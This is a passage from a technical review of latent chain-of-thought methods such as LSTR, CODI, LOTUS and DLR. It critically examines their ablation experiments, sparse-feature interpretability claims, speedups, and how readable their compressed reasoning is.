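CODI also appears to save more time. Shen and colleagues report that it runs about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning on solutions made up only of equations, compared with a speedup of 1.7 calculated from LSTR's figures. The two studies used different hardware and may have counted different parts of the response, so these speedups are only roughly comparable. When Shen and colleagues trained CODI on solutions that included prose, the speedup rose to 5.9, but accuracy on the Llama backbone fell from 55.6% to 49.7%. Wang and colleagues don't report a similar test of LSTR on GSM8K. LSTR might save much more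 time on ordinary prose than on bare equations, but its latent steps would also have to compress longer and less regular text.

### What changing *r* and *k* does

Raising the compression ratio *r* from 1 to 5 shortens the latent trajectory and gradually lowers accuracy on GSM8K-Aug. Between *r* = 2 and *r* = 5, the average trajectory shrinks from 13.2 steps to 5.7, and accuracy falls from 40.2% to 29.5%. The loss is much larger on difficult sets. GSM8K-Aug and GSM-Hard each lose more than a quarter of their score, while SVAMP loses about 9% and MultiArith less than 3%.

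At *r* = 5, the reasoning would take about 61 milliseconds if each step took as long as at *r* = 2. But 29.5% is roughly the accuracy that Dilgren and Wiegreffe, and Shen and colleagues, got from this backbone with direct answers, which take no reasoning time. Wang and colleagues don't report a direct-answer model trained in their setup, where it might score lower, so it is hard to know how much the remaining five or six latent steps contribute.

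They present *r* as a setting that users can change without retraining, but they describe the model in their sparsity experiment as trained at *r* = 2. It is therefore unclear whether a single LSTR model covers the whole range of *r*, as a single CoLaR model does.

The sparsity budget *k* controls how many features can contribute to each step. Wang and colleagues took a model trained with *k* = 128 and varied *k* only at inference. Accuracy rose smoothly as *k* increased, then levelled off at a moderate budget. The number of latent steps hardly changed.

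The smooth curve makes sense, since a smaller *k* removes the features with the smallest contributions first. The skip path also keeps working at any *k*, and an LSTR variant without the sparse path still averages 43.9% over the four sets at *r* = 2. The experiment doesn't show how accurate a model trained with a small budget would be. Such a model could learn to put the essential information into fewer features, whereas lowering the budget of a model trained with a budget of 128 removes information it had learned to rely on.

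Lowering *k* also saves little time. The transcoder has to compute all 32,768 activations before it can select the *k* largest, so the multiplication by *W*₁ takes the same time whatever *k* is. A smaller *k* can reduce only the work of adding up the selected decoder vectors. The setting that matters for speed is *r*, while *k* mainly determines how many features someone would have to examine when inspecting a step.

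## Do the sparse features drive the answer?

LSTR forms each latent vector by adding the outputs of the skip path and the sparse path, but only the sparse path has features that a person can inspect. If the answer depends mostly on the skip path, those features reveal little about how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching off one path at a time in a trained model with *r* = 2. The intact model solved 40.2% of the GSM8K-Aug test problems, compared with 35.2% with the skip path alone and 0.3% with the sparse path alone.

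The model keeps 88% of its accuracy without any features. The 0.3% figure seems to show that the features are useless by themselves, but this interpretation depends on how the model was trained.

### Removing a path before or after training

Wang and colleagues also report variants of LSTR that lack one of the paths. The table compares these variants with the trained model above, using percent accuracy on GSM8K-Aug at *r* = 2. The full model scores 40.2% in this setting.

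| | No skip path | No sparse path |
|---|---|---|
| Path switched off after training | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| Model trained without the path | 35.3 | 34.2 |

The two versions of the paper describe the variants in the second row differently. The first version, from February 2026, says the researchers disabled the components during evaluation, while the revised version calls these variants train-time variants. The numbers fit the revised description, because the variant without the skip path should have scored close to 0.3%, not 35.3%, if the researchers had disabled that path only during evaluation.

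A model that never had a skip path learns to build the whole latent vector from features. In the full model, one term of the training loss gives the two paths different jobs:

*L*(skip) = E‖*Sh*ₜ + *b*₂ − *e*\*ₜ₊₁‖²

Here *e*\*ₜ₊₁ is the merged-token target. This term trains the skip path to predict as much of the target as a linear map can, which leaves the features to correct its errors. Suppose the skip path estimated 590 and the features added 10 to reach 600. Switching off the skip path would then leave only the 10.

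The 0.3% therefore mostly reflects an input that the backbone cannot use. Aswal and colleagues got 7.7% on the same kind of arithmetic from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, LSTR's backbone, with no training on the task, so vectors from the sparse path alone seem to hurt performance. They may also stop the model from ending its latent reasoning, in which case it would never write an answer.

This loss term appears to reward the skip path for carrying anything it can predict, including reasoning content. Wang and colleagues say the term keeps reasoning content out of the skip path, leaving it only predictable background. The skip path is linear, but it can still carry reasoning content because *h*ₜ has already passed through every layer of the backbone. If the backbone has computed 600, the skip path can pass it on, just as a language model's linear output layer can.

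Features seem to matter more when each latent step stands for more tokens, perhaps because a linear map predicts the longer sums less well. Training without the sparse path lowers average accuracy over the four grade-school sets from 48.4% to 43.9% at *r* = 2, and from 43.3% to 35.6% at *r* = 5.

Training without the skip path lowers accuracy much less, by 1.1 points at *r* = 2 and 1.4 at *r* = 5. This variant even beats the full model on MultiArith at *r* = 2 (92.8% to 90.5%) and on SVAMP at *r* = 5 (50.5% to 49.2%), although Wang and colleagues call both paths indispensable. It may be the better choice for inspecting the reasoning, since its latent vectors consist entirely of features and a constant. Its main drawback is a drop of about five points on GSM8K-Aug, and its trajectories on GSM-Hard also grow from 18.5 steps to 24.4.

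### Switching off a few features

In the revised version of the paper, Wang and colleagues also test the effect of removing features. Removing the top one, three, five and ten features lowers accuracy by 4.6, 11.8, 15.1 and 16.5 points, respectively. Removing the same numbers of randomly chosen active features lowers it by at most 2.0 points, and removing the largest coordinates from CoLaR's dense latent vectors lowers accuracy by at most 3.0 points. They take these results as evidence that a few features drive the reasoning.

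The table gives no confidence intervals or sample size. With 200 problems, a score near 40% would have a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the effect of removing a single feature could be mostly noise. Losses of 15 points or more are probably real unless the sample was very small. The answer depends on what the sparse path adds, and the top features have a larger effect than most others.

It is harder to tell how much those features contribute. Removing ten features lowers accuracy by 16.5 points, but switching off the whole sparse path that contains them lowers it by only 5.0. If ablation measured only contribution, removing part of the path shouldn't reduce accuracy more than removing all of it. Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison, which assumes that the two experiments used similar settings. The path experiment used *r* = 2, but the feature table lists neither *r* nor the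 accuracy before ablation. The closest available figure at *r* = 5 is for the variant trained without the sparse path, which scores 8.8 points below the full model on GSM8K-Aug, still only about half the loss from removing ten features.

One explanation is that the features partly cancel each other. Suppose one feature adds (3, 1) to the latent vector and another adds (−3, 1), so together they add (0, 2). Removing both moves the vector a distance of 2, while removing only the first moves it √10, or about 3.2, and leaves the second feature's −3 uncancelled. With 128 active features, removing the ten largest could likewise leave 118 whose sum points in a direction that never occurred in training.

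The experiment that varied the sparsity budget *k* supports the same conclusion. Lowering *k* removes the weakest features first. If accuracy rises steadily from 35.2% with the skip path alone to 40.2% at *k* = 128, keeping only the ten strongest features lowers accuracy by at most five points. Removing those ten would then lower accuracy over three times as much as removing all the others. The drop in the ablation results probably comes both from losing what the features contributed and from the disruption caused by an unfamiliar vector.

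Other latent models show how far disruption can lower accuracy. Aswal and colleagues repeated their removal experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Removing the pause tokens cut their pause-token model's arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. The tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, but other groups got about 30% from the same backbone when they trained it to answer directly. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from suddenly taking away tokens the model had always had.

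Changing a latent vector can also affect the answer more than removing it. In dense models, Chang and colleagues rotated one early latent vector towards a direction that supported the correct answer, without changing its length. This changed 21.5% of answers, twice as many as removing all the latent vectors.

### What a fair comparison would need

Random active features are a useful control, but they usually have smaller activations than the top ones. LSTR keeps every decoder vector at length 1, so removing a feature moves the latent vector by a distance equal to the feature's activation. Removing the top features may therefore affect the answer more just because it moves the latent vector farther.

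Researchers could control for this by moving the vector the same distance in another direction for every top feature they remove, then comparing the losses. Aswal and colleagues included such a control in another experiment, adding random noise to the latent vectors of models built on GPT-2. They scaled the noise to match the part of the vector that varied only with the step number, and accuracy held up on both arithmetic and category puzzles. Random noise is a lenient control, though, because most directions in a large space have little effect. A stricter control for LSTR would change a random mixture of the active features by the same total distance.

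Another improvement would be to replace a feature's activation with its average over many problems instead of zero. This would keep the vector closer to those that occurred in training and remove only what was specific to the problem. Aswal and colleagues similarly used averages to divide each latent vector into a part typical of its step, a part typical of its problem and a remainder. In the GPT-2 models that feed vectors back, removing the remainder hurt arithmetic most and removing the part typical of the step hurt it least. If replacing LSTR's top features with their averages still lowered accuracy by many points, the features would have to carry information about the particular problem.

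The comparison with CoLaR is the weakest part of the feature experiment, because a coordinate is one of the 2,048 numbers in a vector, while each LSTR feature adds a learned direction that can involve all 2,048. If the coordinates of a dense vector were normally distributed, removing the ten largest would take away only about 5% of its squared length. The loss of at most 3 points is therefore weak evidence about whether CoLaR also relies on a few directions.

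Much of a latent vector's influence can lie in a small set of directions that don't match its coordinates, as in the dense models discussed earlier. On LSTR's backbone, Aswal and colleagues found that an average of 168 directions accounted for 95% of the squared gradients in CODI on arithmetic, and 303 in Coconut. A matched test would find CoLaR's ten most influential directions in the same way, remove them, and compare the effect with that of a change to LSTR of the same vector length. LSTR might still concentrate its influence in fewer components, which would make it easier to inspect, but the published comparison doesn't establish this.

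### Amplifying one feature

Wang and colleagues also give one example of amplifying a feature instead of removing it. The feature, which they associate with multiplication, was strongly active in an early latent step as the model solved a GSM8K-Aug problem. When they amplified it, the following steps changed and the final answer became wrong.

This shows that changing one feature can alter the answer, but a wrong answer could equally result from pushing the vector outside its usual range. The example would be stronger if the researchers had predicted the new answer. In the problem about Tom's games, replacing a multiplication feature with an addition feature at the first step should turn 200 × 3 = 600 into 200 + 3 = 203, which would change the final answer from 240 (40% of 600) to 81.2 (40% of 203). If it did, and similar edits worked on many problems, this would be good evidence that the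 features control the operation.

### Which steps matter most

To find out when the important computation happens, Wang and colleagues removed individual latent steps from trajectories of 4 to 35 steps at *r* = 2. They rescaled every trajectory to run from 0 to 1 and recorded which removals made the model fail. These removals were most common in the first 30% of the trajectory and rare in the last 40%, whether the trajectory was short or long. They conclude that the model commits to the core of its solution early and mainly refines it afterwards.

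A simpler explanation for an early peak could be that later steps depend on the early ones, even if much of the calculation happens later. Every later step can attend to an early one, so an early error has more chances to spread. Removing a late step affects little besides the answer, and the model may still be able to recover the missing information from earlier positions. The last tokens of a written solution are also usually the final result, which the model may compute again when it writes the answer.

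The smoothing also hides some detail. If the first step is at 0 and the last at 1, the first 30% of a four-step trajectory contains one step, while the first 30% of a 35-step trajectory contains 11. The curves show how failures are distributed along a trajectory, so a sharp early peak could represent many failures or only a few.

Coconut and CODI don't show the same consistent early peak. When *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* zeroed one latent vector at a time, the effect often peaked at a middle step. These models always take six steps, and the experiments may have removed steps in different ways, so it is unclear whether LSTR's sparse design causes the difference.

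The same paper also stopped latent reasoning after each step and decoded an answer. On GSM8K, the share of problems answered correctly at that step or an earlier one often kept growing until the sixth step. Some of this growth may be chance, because a problem counts as solved once any step gives the right answer, so the share can never fall. Still, a late step may help solve additional problems even though removing it rarely breaks a working solution. Stopping LSTR early would test whether its late steps only refine the answer.

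### Do correct solutions reuse the same features?

Wang and colleagues compared the active features in correct and incorrect trajectories and found that both use a similar number on average. Incorrect trajectories start with a larger, less stable set, while correct ones gradually settle on fewer features. Features are also more likely to stay active from one step to the next when the answer is right. The researchers infer that successful reasoning depends on using features in a more organised way, not on using more of them.

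The difference could come from the problems themselves. A harder problem may involve more numbers and operations, which would both activate more varied features and make an error more likely. Researchers could control for this by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, or at least at problems with equally long solutions. They could then force a feature to stay active from one step to the next and see whether accuracy improves. Without such tests, there is no evidence that persistence prevents errors, though it may help to predict them.

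Persistence isn't always a sign of useful reasoning. In Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, Aswal and colleagues found that latent vectors changed least on the category puzzles, where the models didn't need them. High persistence in LSTR could mean that the model retains an important quantity, or that consecutive steps contain similar information. In one example from Wang and colleagues, neighbouring latent vectors are very similar, but the first and last have a cosine similarity of only 0.34, so the vectors change considerably over that trajectory.

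Across the whole dictionary, the model uses some features far more often than others. Wang and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all features are active equally often and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly all the activity. The coefficient is 0.93 for the full model and 0.71 for the variant without a skip path. They argue that the skip path handles common background information, letting the features specialise.

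That explanation is plausible, but the Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the model uses its features, and specialisation is only one possible cause of unevenness. A few features that activate at almost every step would raise the coefficient, and those would be the least specialised. Unused features would raise it too, if the calculation includes them. For example, the coefficient would be 0.93 if the model used about 2,300 of its 32,768 features equally often and never used the others, and 0.71 if it used about 9,500. The lower value may therefore only mean that a model needs more of its dictionary when it has to build the whole latent vector from features. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many features are never active and how many are almost always active.

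### What happens outside the transcoder

Even a perfect test of the features would cover only one part of each latent step. The transcoder receives a single hidden state and has no access to other positions in the text. When the model multiplies 200 by 3 in the problem about Tom's games, the backbone's attention has to bring the two numbers together first. The backbone's later layers may then complete the multiplication, so the hidden state already contains 600 when it reaches the transcoder. In that case, a feature associated with multiplication might only record an operation the backbone has already performed.

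Wang and colleagues describe the features as reasoning operators. To support that, they would need to show that the transcoder computes something not already in its input. Researchers could look for an intermediate result, such as 600, in *h*ₜ and in the next latent vector, then check whether removing a feature prevents the result from appearing. If a linear map can already read the result from *h*ₜ, the transcoder probably just passes it on.

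Later steps can also get information from earlier ones without the latent vector, by attending to the backbone's stored keys and values. If a middle layer computes 600 during the first latent step, later steps can use that result even if no feature represents it and an experimenter removes it from the next latent vector. A feature ablation can therefore miss information as well as exaggerate its importance, because the backbone may have another copy.

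How much these other routes matter seems to depend on how the model was trained. Aswal and colleagues copied the hidden states at all latent positions from a run on one arithmetic problem into a run on another, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the backbone. This largely restored the first problem's output in CODI but had almost no effect in Coconut. With GPT-2 as the backbone, copying only the prompt positions also restored much of the first problem's output in CODI, so even a model that responds strongly to its latent positions can have a second route to the answer. The same experiment on LSTR could test which component carries the answer by separately copying the feature activations, the skip path's output, and the backbone's stored keys and values.

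## Can a person read the sparse trajectory?

Switching off a feature can show that it affects the answer, but not what it stands for. To label features, Wang and colleagues compare each feature's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the latent vector, with the embeddings of the tokens in the vocabulary. If *dᵢ* is the decoder vector of feature *i* and *u*ᵥ the embedding of token *v*, the label is the token with the highest cosine similarity,

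(*dᵢ* · *u*ᵥ) / (‖*dᵢ*‖ ‖*u*ᵥ‖)

This applies vocabulary projection to one feature instead of a whole hidden state. The approach is reasonable because the latent vector enters the model in place of a token embedding, so decoder vectors and embeddings share a space.

However, even a meaningless direction has a nearest token. Llama-3.2-1B has about 128,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,048 coordinates. If those embeddings pointed in random directions, a random decoder vector would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the nearest one, so a label means little unless its similarity is well above that. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared 83 concepts with the decoder vectors of a published autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and found that a handful of those vectors were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Similarly, a few tokens could label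 many unrelated LSTR features.

### One solved problem

In Wang and colleagues' published example, the model correctly solves a word problem from GSM8K-Aug. At the early latent steps, the most active features have labels such as "10", "/" and "2". At later steps, "15" becomes more prominent. This looks like a calculation that moves from its inputs to its result, but the labels are consistent with more than one calculation, including 10/2=5 followed by 5×3=15 and 10/2=5 followed by 10+5=15.

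When the researchers amplified the early feature they associate with multiplication, the model activated similar number features at first, but its trajectory then moved away and led to the wrong answer. The label doesn't help explain this. Multiplying 5 by 3 "more strongly" has no meaning in arithmetic, so the label gives no basis for predicting what amplification would do.

A single selected case shows that some trajectories have sensible labels, but not how many do. Even if only one trajectory in twenty looked this clear, the 1,319 test problems would include about 66 to choose from.

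### A narrower claim in the revised paper

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, concludes from this case that individual features act as "interpretable reasoning operators". The revised version calls the comparison with token embeddings a weak probe and does not settle what the features mean. It now mainly claims that the active features help cause the next latent vector, based on the feature-removal experiment.

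The new claim is easier to defend, but it is a different kind of claim. LSTR makes the trajectory inspectable in the sense that an experimenter can list the active features at a step, remove one and measure the effect, without knowing what any of them represents. The paper no longer claims to show whether a person who reads that list learns how the model reached its answer.

### What a feature adds and what activates it

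A feature's label comes only from its decoder vector, while its encoder vector and the competition for the 128 places in each step determine when it is active.

There is little reason to expect the two vectors to resemble each other. An autoencoder's input and output are the same kind of vector, but LSTR reads a hidden state from the top of the backbone and produces an input for the bottom. Wang and colleagues also initialize the encoder with orthogonal weights instead of copying the decoder's.

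Suppose a feature is labeled "3". It might activate when the question contains the word "triple", when the model has just computed 21/7, or when the solution is about to divide by the number of children in a family. In each case it adds something like "3" to the next input. The label would correctly describe what the next step receives, but it wouldn't explain why the model put it there, which we need to know to explain the reasoning.

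Bal shows that an autoencoder component can match a feature's direction without activating when the feature is present. He trained autoencoders on a toy model whose true features he knew, and counted a feature as found if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. He then checked whether the matching component activated when the feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of 22 matched components never did. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 never did, including some with a similarity close to 1. Activating some of these components by hand still steered the model precisely, although removing them had no effect.

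These are autoencoders in a very small artificial setting, and the features in Wang and colleagues' example were plainly active. The lesson for LSTR is that even a perfect match between a decoder vector and a token doesn't establish when the feature activates, and successful steering can't confirm a description of when it activates.

### A compressed copy of the written solution

The labels in the example look like arithmetic partly because LSTR's training targets are sums of token embeddings from the written solution. At *r* = 1, each target is a single token embedding, standardised to a common scale. A model that matched these targets exactly would produce the written solution one token embedding at a time, and anyone could turn it back into text by looking up the nearest token to each embedding.

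At *r* = 2, a block that contains "3" and "×" has the target

*e* = (*u*₃ + *u*ₓ) / √2

where *u*₃ and *u*ₓ are the standardised embeddings of "3" and "×". This target still clearly resembles both tokens, so at low compression ratios the latent trajectory is partly a compressed copy of text.

The training targets consist of the symbols in the written solution. If that solution begins with 10/2, a model that learned its targets should produce vectors resembling "10", "/" and "2" early on, whether its features are reasoning operators or only the parts from which it assembles token embeddings. Labels that follow the arithmetic therefore don't show which kind of features the model has, although Wang and colleagues find the match notable in the February version because training includes no explicit supervision on symbols.

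The sparse path could do the second of these with very few active features. Solutions in GSM8K-Aug consist of numbers, operators and a few brackets, so a dictionary of 32,768 features has room for a separate feature for nearly every common token. At *r* = 2, two active features would then be enough for each target. Nobody has shown that LSTR's dictionary works this way, and the skip path complicates this explanation, but it is simple enough that researchers should rule it out before they call a feature an operator.

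Uncertainty can also look like reasoning. LSTR's main loss is a squared error, and when several targets are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected error is their average. If the next block is equally likely to be "3 ×" or "3 +", the best prediction is

(*u*₃ + ½*u*ₓ + ½*u*₊) / √2

When the model fails to predict which symbol comes next, this vector can contain both "×" and "+", and a reader might mistake that for two calculations running at once.

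### Reading the same tokens without a transcoder

If the trajectory is a compressed copy of text, a reader may not need the features and could instead compare the whole latent vector with the token embeddings. Tan and colleagues did this for the spoon problem with CoLaR, which has no transcoder. Even at *r* = 5, the tokens missing from the nearest matches were mainly uninformative ones, such as brackets.

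For LSTR, reading the whole vector has an advantage over reading feature labels, because the vector contains what both the skip path and the features contribute. The features mostly correct what the skip path has already predicted, so their labels can omit a number that the skip path supplies. If the skip path adds "3" and the features add "×", someone who reads only the features will miss the 3.

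The model's language-modelling head, the output layer that normally predicts the next token, may be even more convenient. Training makes this head spread its probability over the tokens in the next block, so the *r* most likely tokens at each latent step would form a rough transcript. The head uses the same hidden state *h*ₜ as the transcoder, and CoLaR already runs it at every latent step to decide when to stop, so reading its other probabilities takes almost no extra compute.

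This should work for both LSTR and CoLaR. If it does, the trajectory is readable because of their shared training targets, not sparsity. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results also suggest that readability doesn't depend on sparsity, since vocabulary projection often recovered the calculations of the dense models they studied. Chang and colleagues reconstructed written steps with a linear map, and *SPOT* (2026) trains latent states so that the original head can decode them into keywords.

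A transcript from the head may list a token that the latent vector doesn't carry forward or that later steps ignore. It also doesn't show when the same token appears for different reasons. Features could be worth the extra effort here. If one feature adds "3" when the number comes from the question and another when the model has just calculated it, a reader could use the features to tell the two cases apart.

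### What a test of readability would need

Researchers could test whether features do this by describing each one and scoring how well the description predicts the latent steps at which the feature is active in unseen problems. This resembles the automated scoring of ordinary transcoders, but the unseen problems should include some designed to make the description's predictions fail.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected autoencoder features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few words or phrases associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote other non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases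 of reasoning that didn't, so no feature passed every test.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, based on a simplified model. A cue such as the word "wait" is the same every time, while the reasoning around it varies in many directions, and a sparse code tends to keep the stable cue and suppress the rest. Their standard is strict, and a feature that fails it could still be useful. LSTR's latent steps also contain no prose with words like "wait", but the symbol "×" in the targets is just as stable a cue.

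For LSTR, the researchers would have to make these changes in the question. In the problem about Tom's games, they could replace "triple in value" with "rise in value by 200%", and a multiplication feature should stay active. The feature should stay off for "Tom went to the shop three times and spent $200 in total", which contains "three times" but needs no multiplication. They could also test whether a feature represents an operation or its symbol. Halving can appear in a solution as /2 or as ×0.5. A feature for halving should be active in both cases, but a feature for the token "/" only in the first.

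Descriptions should also let an experimenter predict the exact new answer before editing a feature. But here too there is a cheaper method to beat. Because the targets are sums of embeddings, an experimenter can replace a token in the latent vector directly:

*e* ← *e* + (*u*₄ − *u*₃) / √*r*

In Tom's problem, this would change 200 × 3 to 200 × 4, and the answer from 240 to 320. The same method can replace "×" with "+". If these edits produce the predicted answer as often as feature edits do, the transcoder adds little control.

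The comparison should also test how well people can read the trajectories. Two groups could read the same trajectories, one seeing the described features and the other only the head's most likely tokens. Both would try to name the intermediate results, say whether the answer is wrong, and find the step where the mistake happened. A third group could read a CoLaR model's trajectories in the same way, to check whether training with sparse features made the transcript itself clearer or less clear.

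Finally, researchers would have to repeat the training with different random seeds, since ordinary sparse dictionaries often change between runs. LSTR makes the runs fairly easy to compare because the token embeddings stay fixed, so decoder vectors from different runs lie in the same space. But features that copy a token embedding might reappear in every run only because the targets stay the same. It would be more informative if features that don't resemble any token also reappeared and their descriptions still led to correct predictions.

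### The number of features to read

Even with accurate descriptions of the features, a reader would have a lot to get through. At *r* = 2, an average GSM8K-Aug problem takes 13.18 latent steps. Each step has up to 128 active features, for a total of as many as 1,687 activations, compared with about 26 tokens in a written solution. In the MATH experiment with the DeepSeek backbone, the maximum is about 9,300 activations, compared with 198 written tokens.

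Describing the dictionary is a smaller problem than reading a trajectory, because researchers would do it only once per trained model, and the model seems to rely mostly on a small part of its dictionary. A reader could also look at only the ten strongest features in each step, or about 130 entries per problem. This would be a reasonable first look, but it leaves out the skip path and up to 118 weaker features per step, which together may hold a number the reader needs.

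Training with a smaller sparsity budget would shorten the list of active features at each step without hiding any of them, but Wang and colleagues trained only with *k* = 128. Each target contains only *r* tokens, so eight features per step might be enough at *r* = 2. If so, a person could read each step in full, but each feature might represent little more than a single token.

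## Which other designs make compressed reasoning easier to inspect?

If an LSTR feature represents little more than a token, researchers could leave out the dictionary and train the hidden states to match tokens directly. Several groups have tried versions of this. Others give the model a new vocabulary for its hidden steps, or leave the model unchanged and fit sparse features to it afterwards.

### Hidden states that match the written solution

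LOTUS, the method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, gives every token of the written solution its own place in the hidden reasoning. It inserts 150 positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. The model processes all 150 positions at once, adds the resulting hidden states to the positions' starting vectors *E*, and runs again for six rounds:

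*h*⁽ᵗ⁾ = *F*(*E* + *h*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

After the last round, the model's ordinary output layer has to predict the matching written token from each hidden state. In the problem about Tom's games, the first block would have to give 200, ×, 3, = and 600. A second loss trains the model to answer from the hidden states without turning them into tokens.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS solved 70.0% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 60.8% for CODI. Its reasoning took 133 milliseconds instead of 339. On solutions written in full sentences, LOTUS was about as accurate as written reasoning and 6.9 times as fast.

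LOTUS saves time but not computation. It updates 150 positions in each of six rounds, or 900 updates in total, while an average solution written in equations needs about 25. A graphics processor can update the 150 positions in parallel, which works well when the processor solves one problem at a time, as it did in these measurements. The speed advantage could shrink on a processor already busy with many problems.

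The final hidden states in LOTUS are easy to read. The output layer ranked the correct token first at 70.9% of positions and in the top five at 85.8%. Each token has its own position, so the order of the tokens is also preserved. The merged targets in LSTR and CoLaR can be identical for 12/4 and 4/12, but in LOTUS the two look different.

LOTUS's developers also looked for numbers from valid solutions other than the one in the dataset. At its most likely position, such a number typically had a probability of about 1.4%, compared with 0.03% for random numbers. The model may be representing more than one route to the answer, or these numbers may just be plausible guesses based on the question.

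It is less clear how much the answer depends on the readable tokens. A version of LOTUS trained only on answers still scored 63.3%, although its output layer ranked the written token first at just 9.4% of positions. Training the model to match the written steps as well adds about seven points, either because the model uses the tokens or because they make training easier. A version trained only to match the written tokens ranked them first at just 9.1% of positions, which is odd, since its loss trains exactly this prediction. The developers attribute this to the missing answer loss, which they say coordinates the blocks. Their main analysis only reads the hidden states. A more direct test would edit the 600 in Tom's first block and check whether the answer changes to match.

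### Hidden steps that a decoder can translate

During training, *SIM-CoT* uses a second language model that receives one latent vector and learns to write the matching step, such as 200×3=600. Its errors are also used to adjust the vector. Researchers can keep this second model after training to translate the latent steps into text.

A decoded step includes its operator, which latent vectors can otherwise lose. SIM-CoT reports that when Coconut was trained with five latent tokens instead of the usual three, accuracy fell to 12.5%, and projecting the latent vectors onto the vocabulary showed mostly numbers and almost no operators. On GPT-2, adding the decoder to Coconut raised accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning. But on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LOTUS reports 62.3% for SIM-CoT built on CODI, nine points below written reasoning.

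The translation may contain more than the vector does, because the decoder is a language model that can do arithmetic. If the vector holds only 200×3, the decoder could compute the 600 itself. The LOTUS paper reports a test of a variant with a similar decoder. The correct token ranked first 64.5% of the time when the decoder wrote out the steps, but only 12.4% of the time when its output layer was applied directly to the latent vectors. Training hadn't prepared the vectors for direct reading, so the gap doesn't prove that the decoder supplies the missing content itself. Still, a person reading the translations would depend heavily on the decoder.

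Li and colleagues point out that 99% of the training problems have fewer than six steps, so the last few of SIM-CoT's six vectors often have no step to match. The average cosine similarity among the last three vectors was 0.81, compared with 0.59 among the first three.

Prototype-Mediated Process Supervision (PMPS) replaces one-to-one matching with a shared set of 24 or 32 learned reference vectors. It compares both latent vectors and the written solution's hidden states with this set, giving each one weights that sum to 1. A latent vector matches a written token to the extent that their weights agree, and training makes the matched weights more alike. A balancing step spreads the vectors in each batch about evenly over the reference vectors to keep them from all becoming the same. Early in training, the method favours matches at the same relative position in the solution, but this preference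 gradually fades.

On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, PMPS scores 63.5% and written reasoning scores 71.3%. On the harder MATH problems, the scores are 11.0% and 21.0%. In one example, a woman pays 500 dollars for the material of a brooch, 800 for the jeweller's work, and 10% of that total for insurance. Projecting the latent vectors onto the vocabulary gives 1300 at the second vector and 130 at the fourth, and the model correctly answers 1430. Li and colleagues caution that such readings don't explain what caused the answer. They discard the reference vectors after training, but a researcher could keep them as labels for the latent steps. A set of 24 labels would be much easier to learn than LSTR's 32,768 features, but each label would have to cover a wide range of content.

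### A new vocabulary for hidden steps

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the latent vectors with new tokens. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), turns a written solution into an image and compresses the image into a few vectors with an encoder built to read text from images. It then replaces each vector with the nearest one in a learned list of 10,000. The entries in this list are added to the model's vocabulary, and the model learns to generate a short sequence of them before the answer, just as it generates words.

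Each new token has one fixed embedding, so choosing a token rounds a slightly wrong hidden state to an exact entry, as in written reasoning. Rounding also limits how much information a sequence can carry. One token from a list of 10,000 carries at most about 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,000), so the average sequence of 6.5 tokens carries at most about 86 bits. LSTR's vectors have no comparable limit, because their active features can take any positive strength and the skip path adds further information. In both methods, later positions can also use the backbone's stored keys and values.

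DLR's compression lowers accuracy. With Qwen3-4B, DLR scored 62.2% on GSM8K, while written reasoning scored 83.1% with about 120 tokens. Chang and colleagues report that DLR outperforms earlier latent methods, but they list 7.3% for CODI, far below the 27.4% for direct answers. The CODI baseline almost certainly failed to train properly, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether discrete tokens are better than continuous vectors.

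A separate decoder translates the new tokens into text. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the decoder writes that he runs 3×60=180 miles and then 180×3=540 miles, although the problem is in metres. The arithmetic is right and takes a different route from the reference solution, which first counts nine sprints. In another problem, the decoder changes the name Eliza to Ethan. Chang and colleagues treat these errors as inconsequential because they don't affect the calculation. But someone monitoring the model can't tell from the text whether the model used a unit or the decoder invented it.

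Reinforcement learning could make the translations look better than they are. The software gives a second model the question and the translated reasoning, and rewards the first model if the second answers correctly. For the version of Qwen that also accepts images, this reward raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the second model can often solve the problem alone, so its success is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Even a translation that leads the second model to the right answer may describe a different calculation from the one the first model used.

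### Named features during pretraining

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, put sparse features inside a model's computation a year before LSTR. Their method, CoCoMix, starts with an existing sparse autoencoder for a small GPT-2 model. For each token of the training text, it selects the autoencoder features that most affect GPT-2's prediction of the next token. A new model then learns to predict the indices of those features from its own hidden state. If *z* contains the predicted scores, the method computes

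*c* = *W* TopK(*z*) + *b*

and inserts *c* as an extra position after the current token's hidden state. The remaining layers can attend to it like any other position.

In a model with 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix matched ordinary pretraining with 21.5% fewer training tokens. It saves a smaller share of computation, if any, because the extra positions mean each token takes more computation to process. CoCoMix adds concepts while the model reads or writes ordinary text. It doesn't replace written reasoning, and it has no loop of latent steps.

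The features can be identified before training begins, unlike LSTR's. If researchers have already described feature 500 of the GPT-2 autoencoder, they have a first guess about what the new model predicts when it selects that feature. The guess could still be wrong, because training sets *W*, which determines how the feature affects later layers. Tack and colleagues report that changing the predicted concepts steers the generated text, which offers a direct way to check the guess. The ordinary hidden states also continue through the model, so information can bypass the features, as it can in LSTR.

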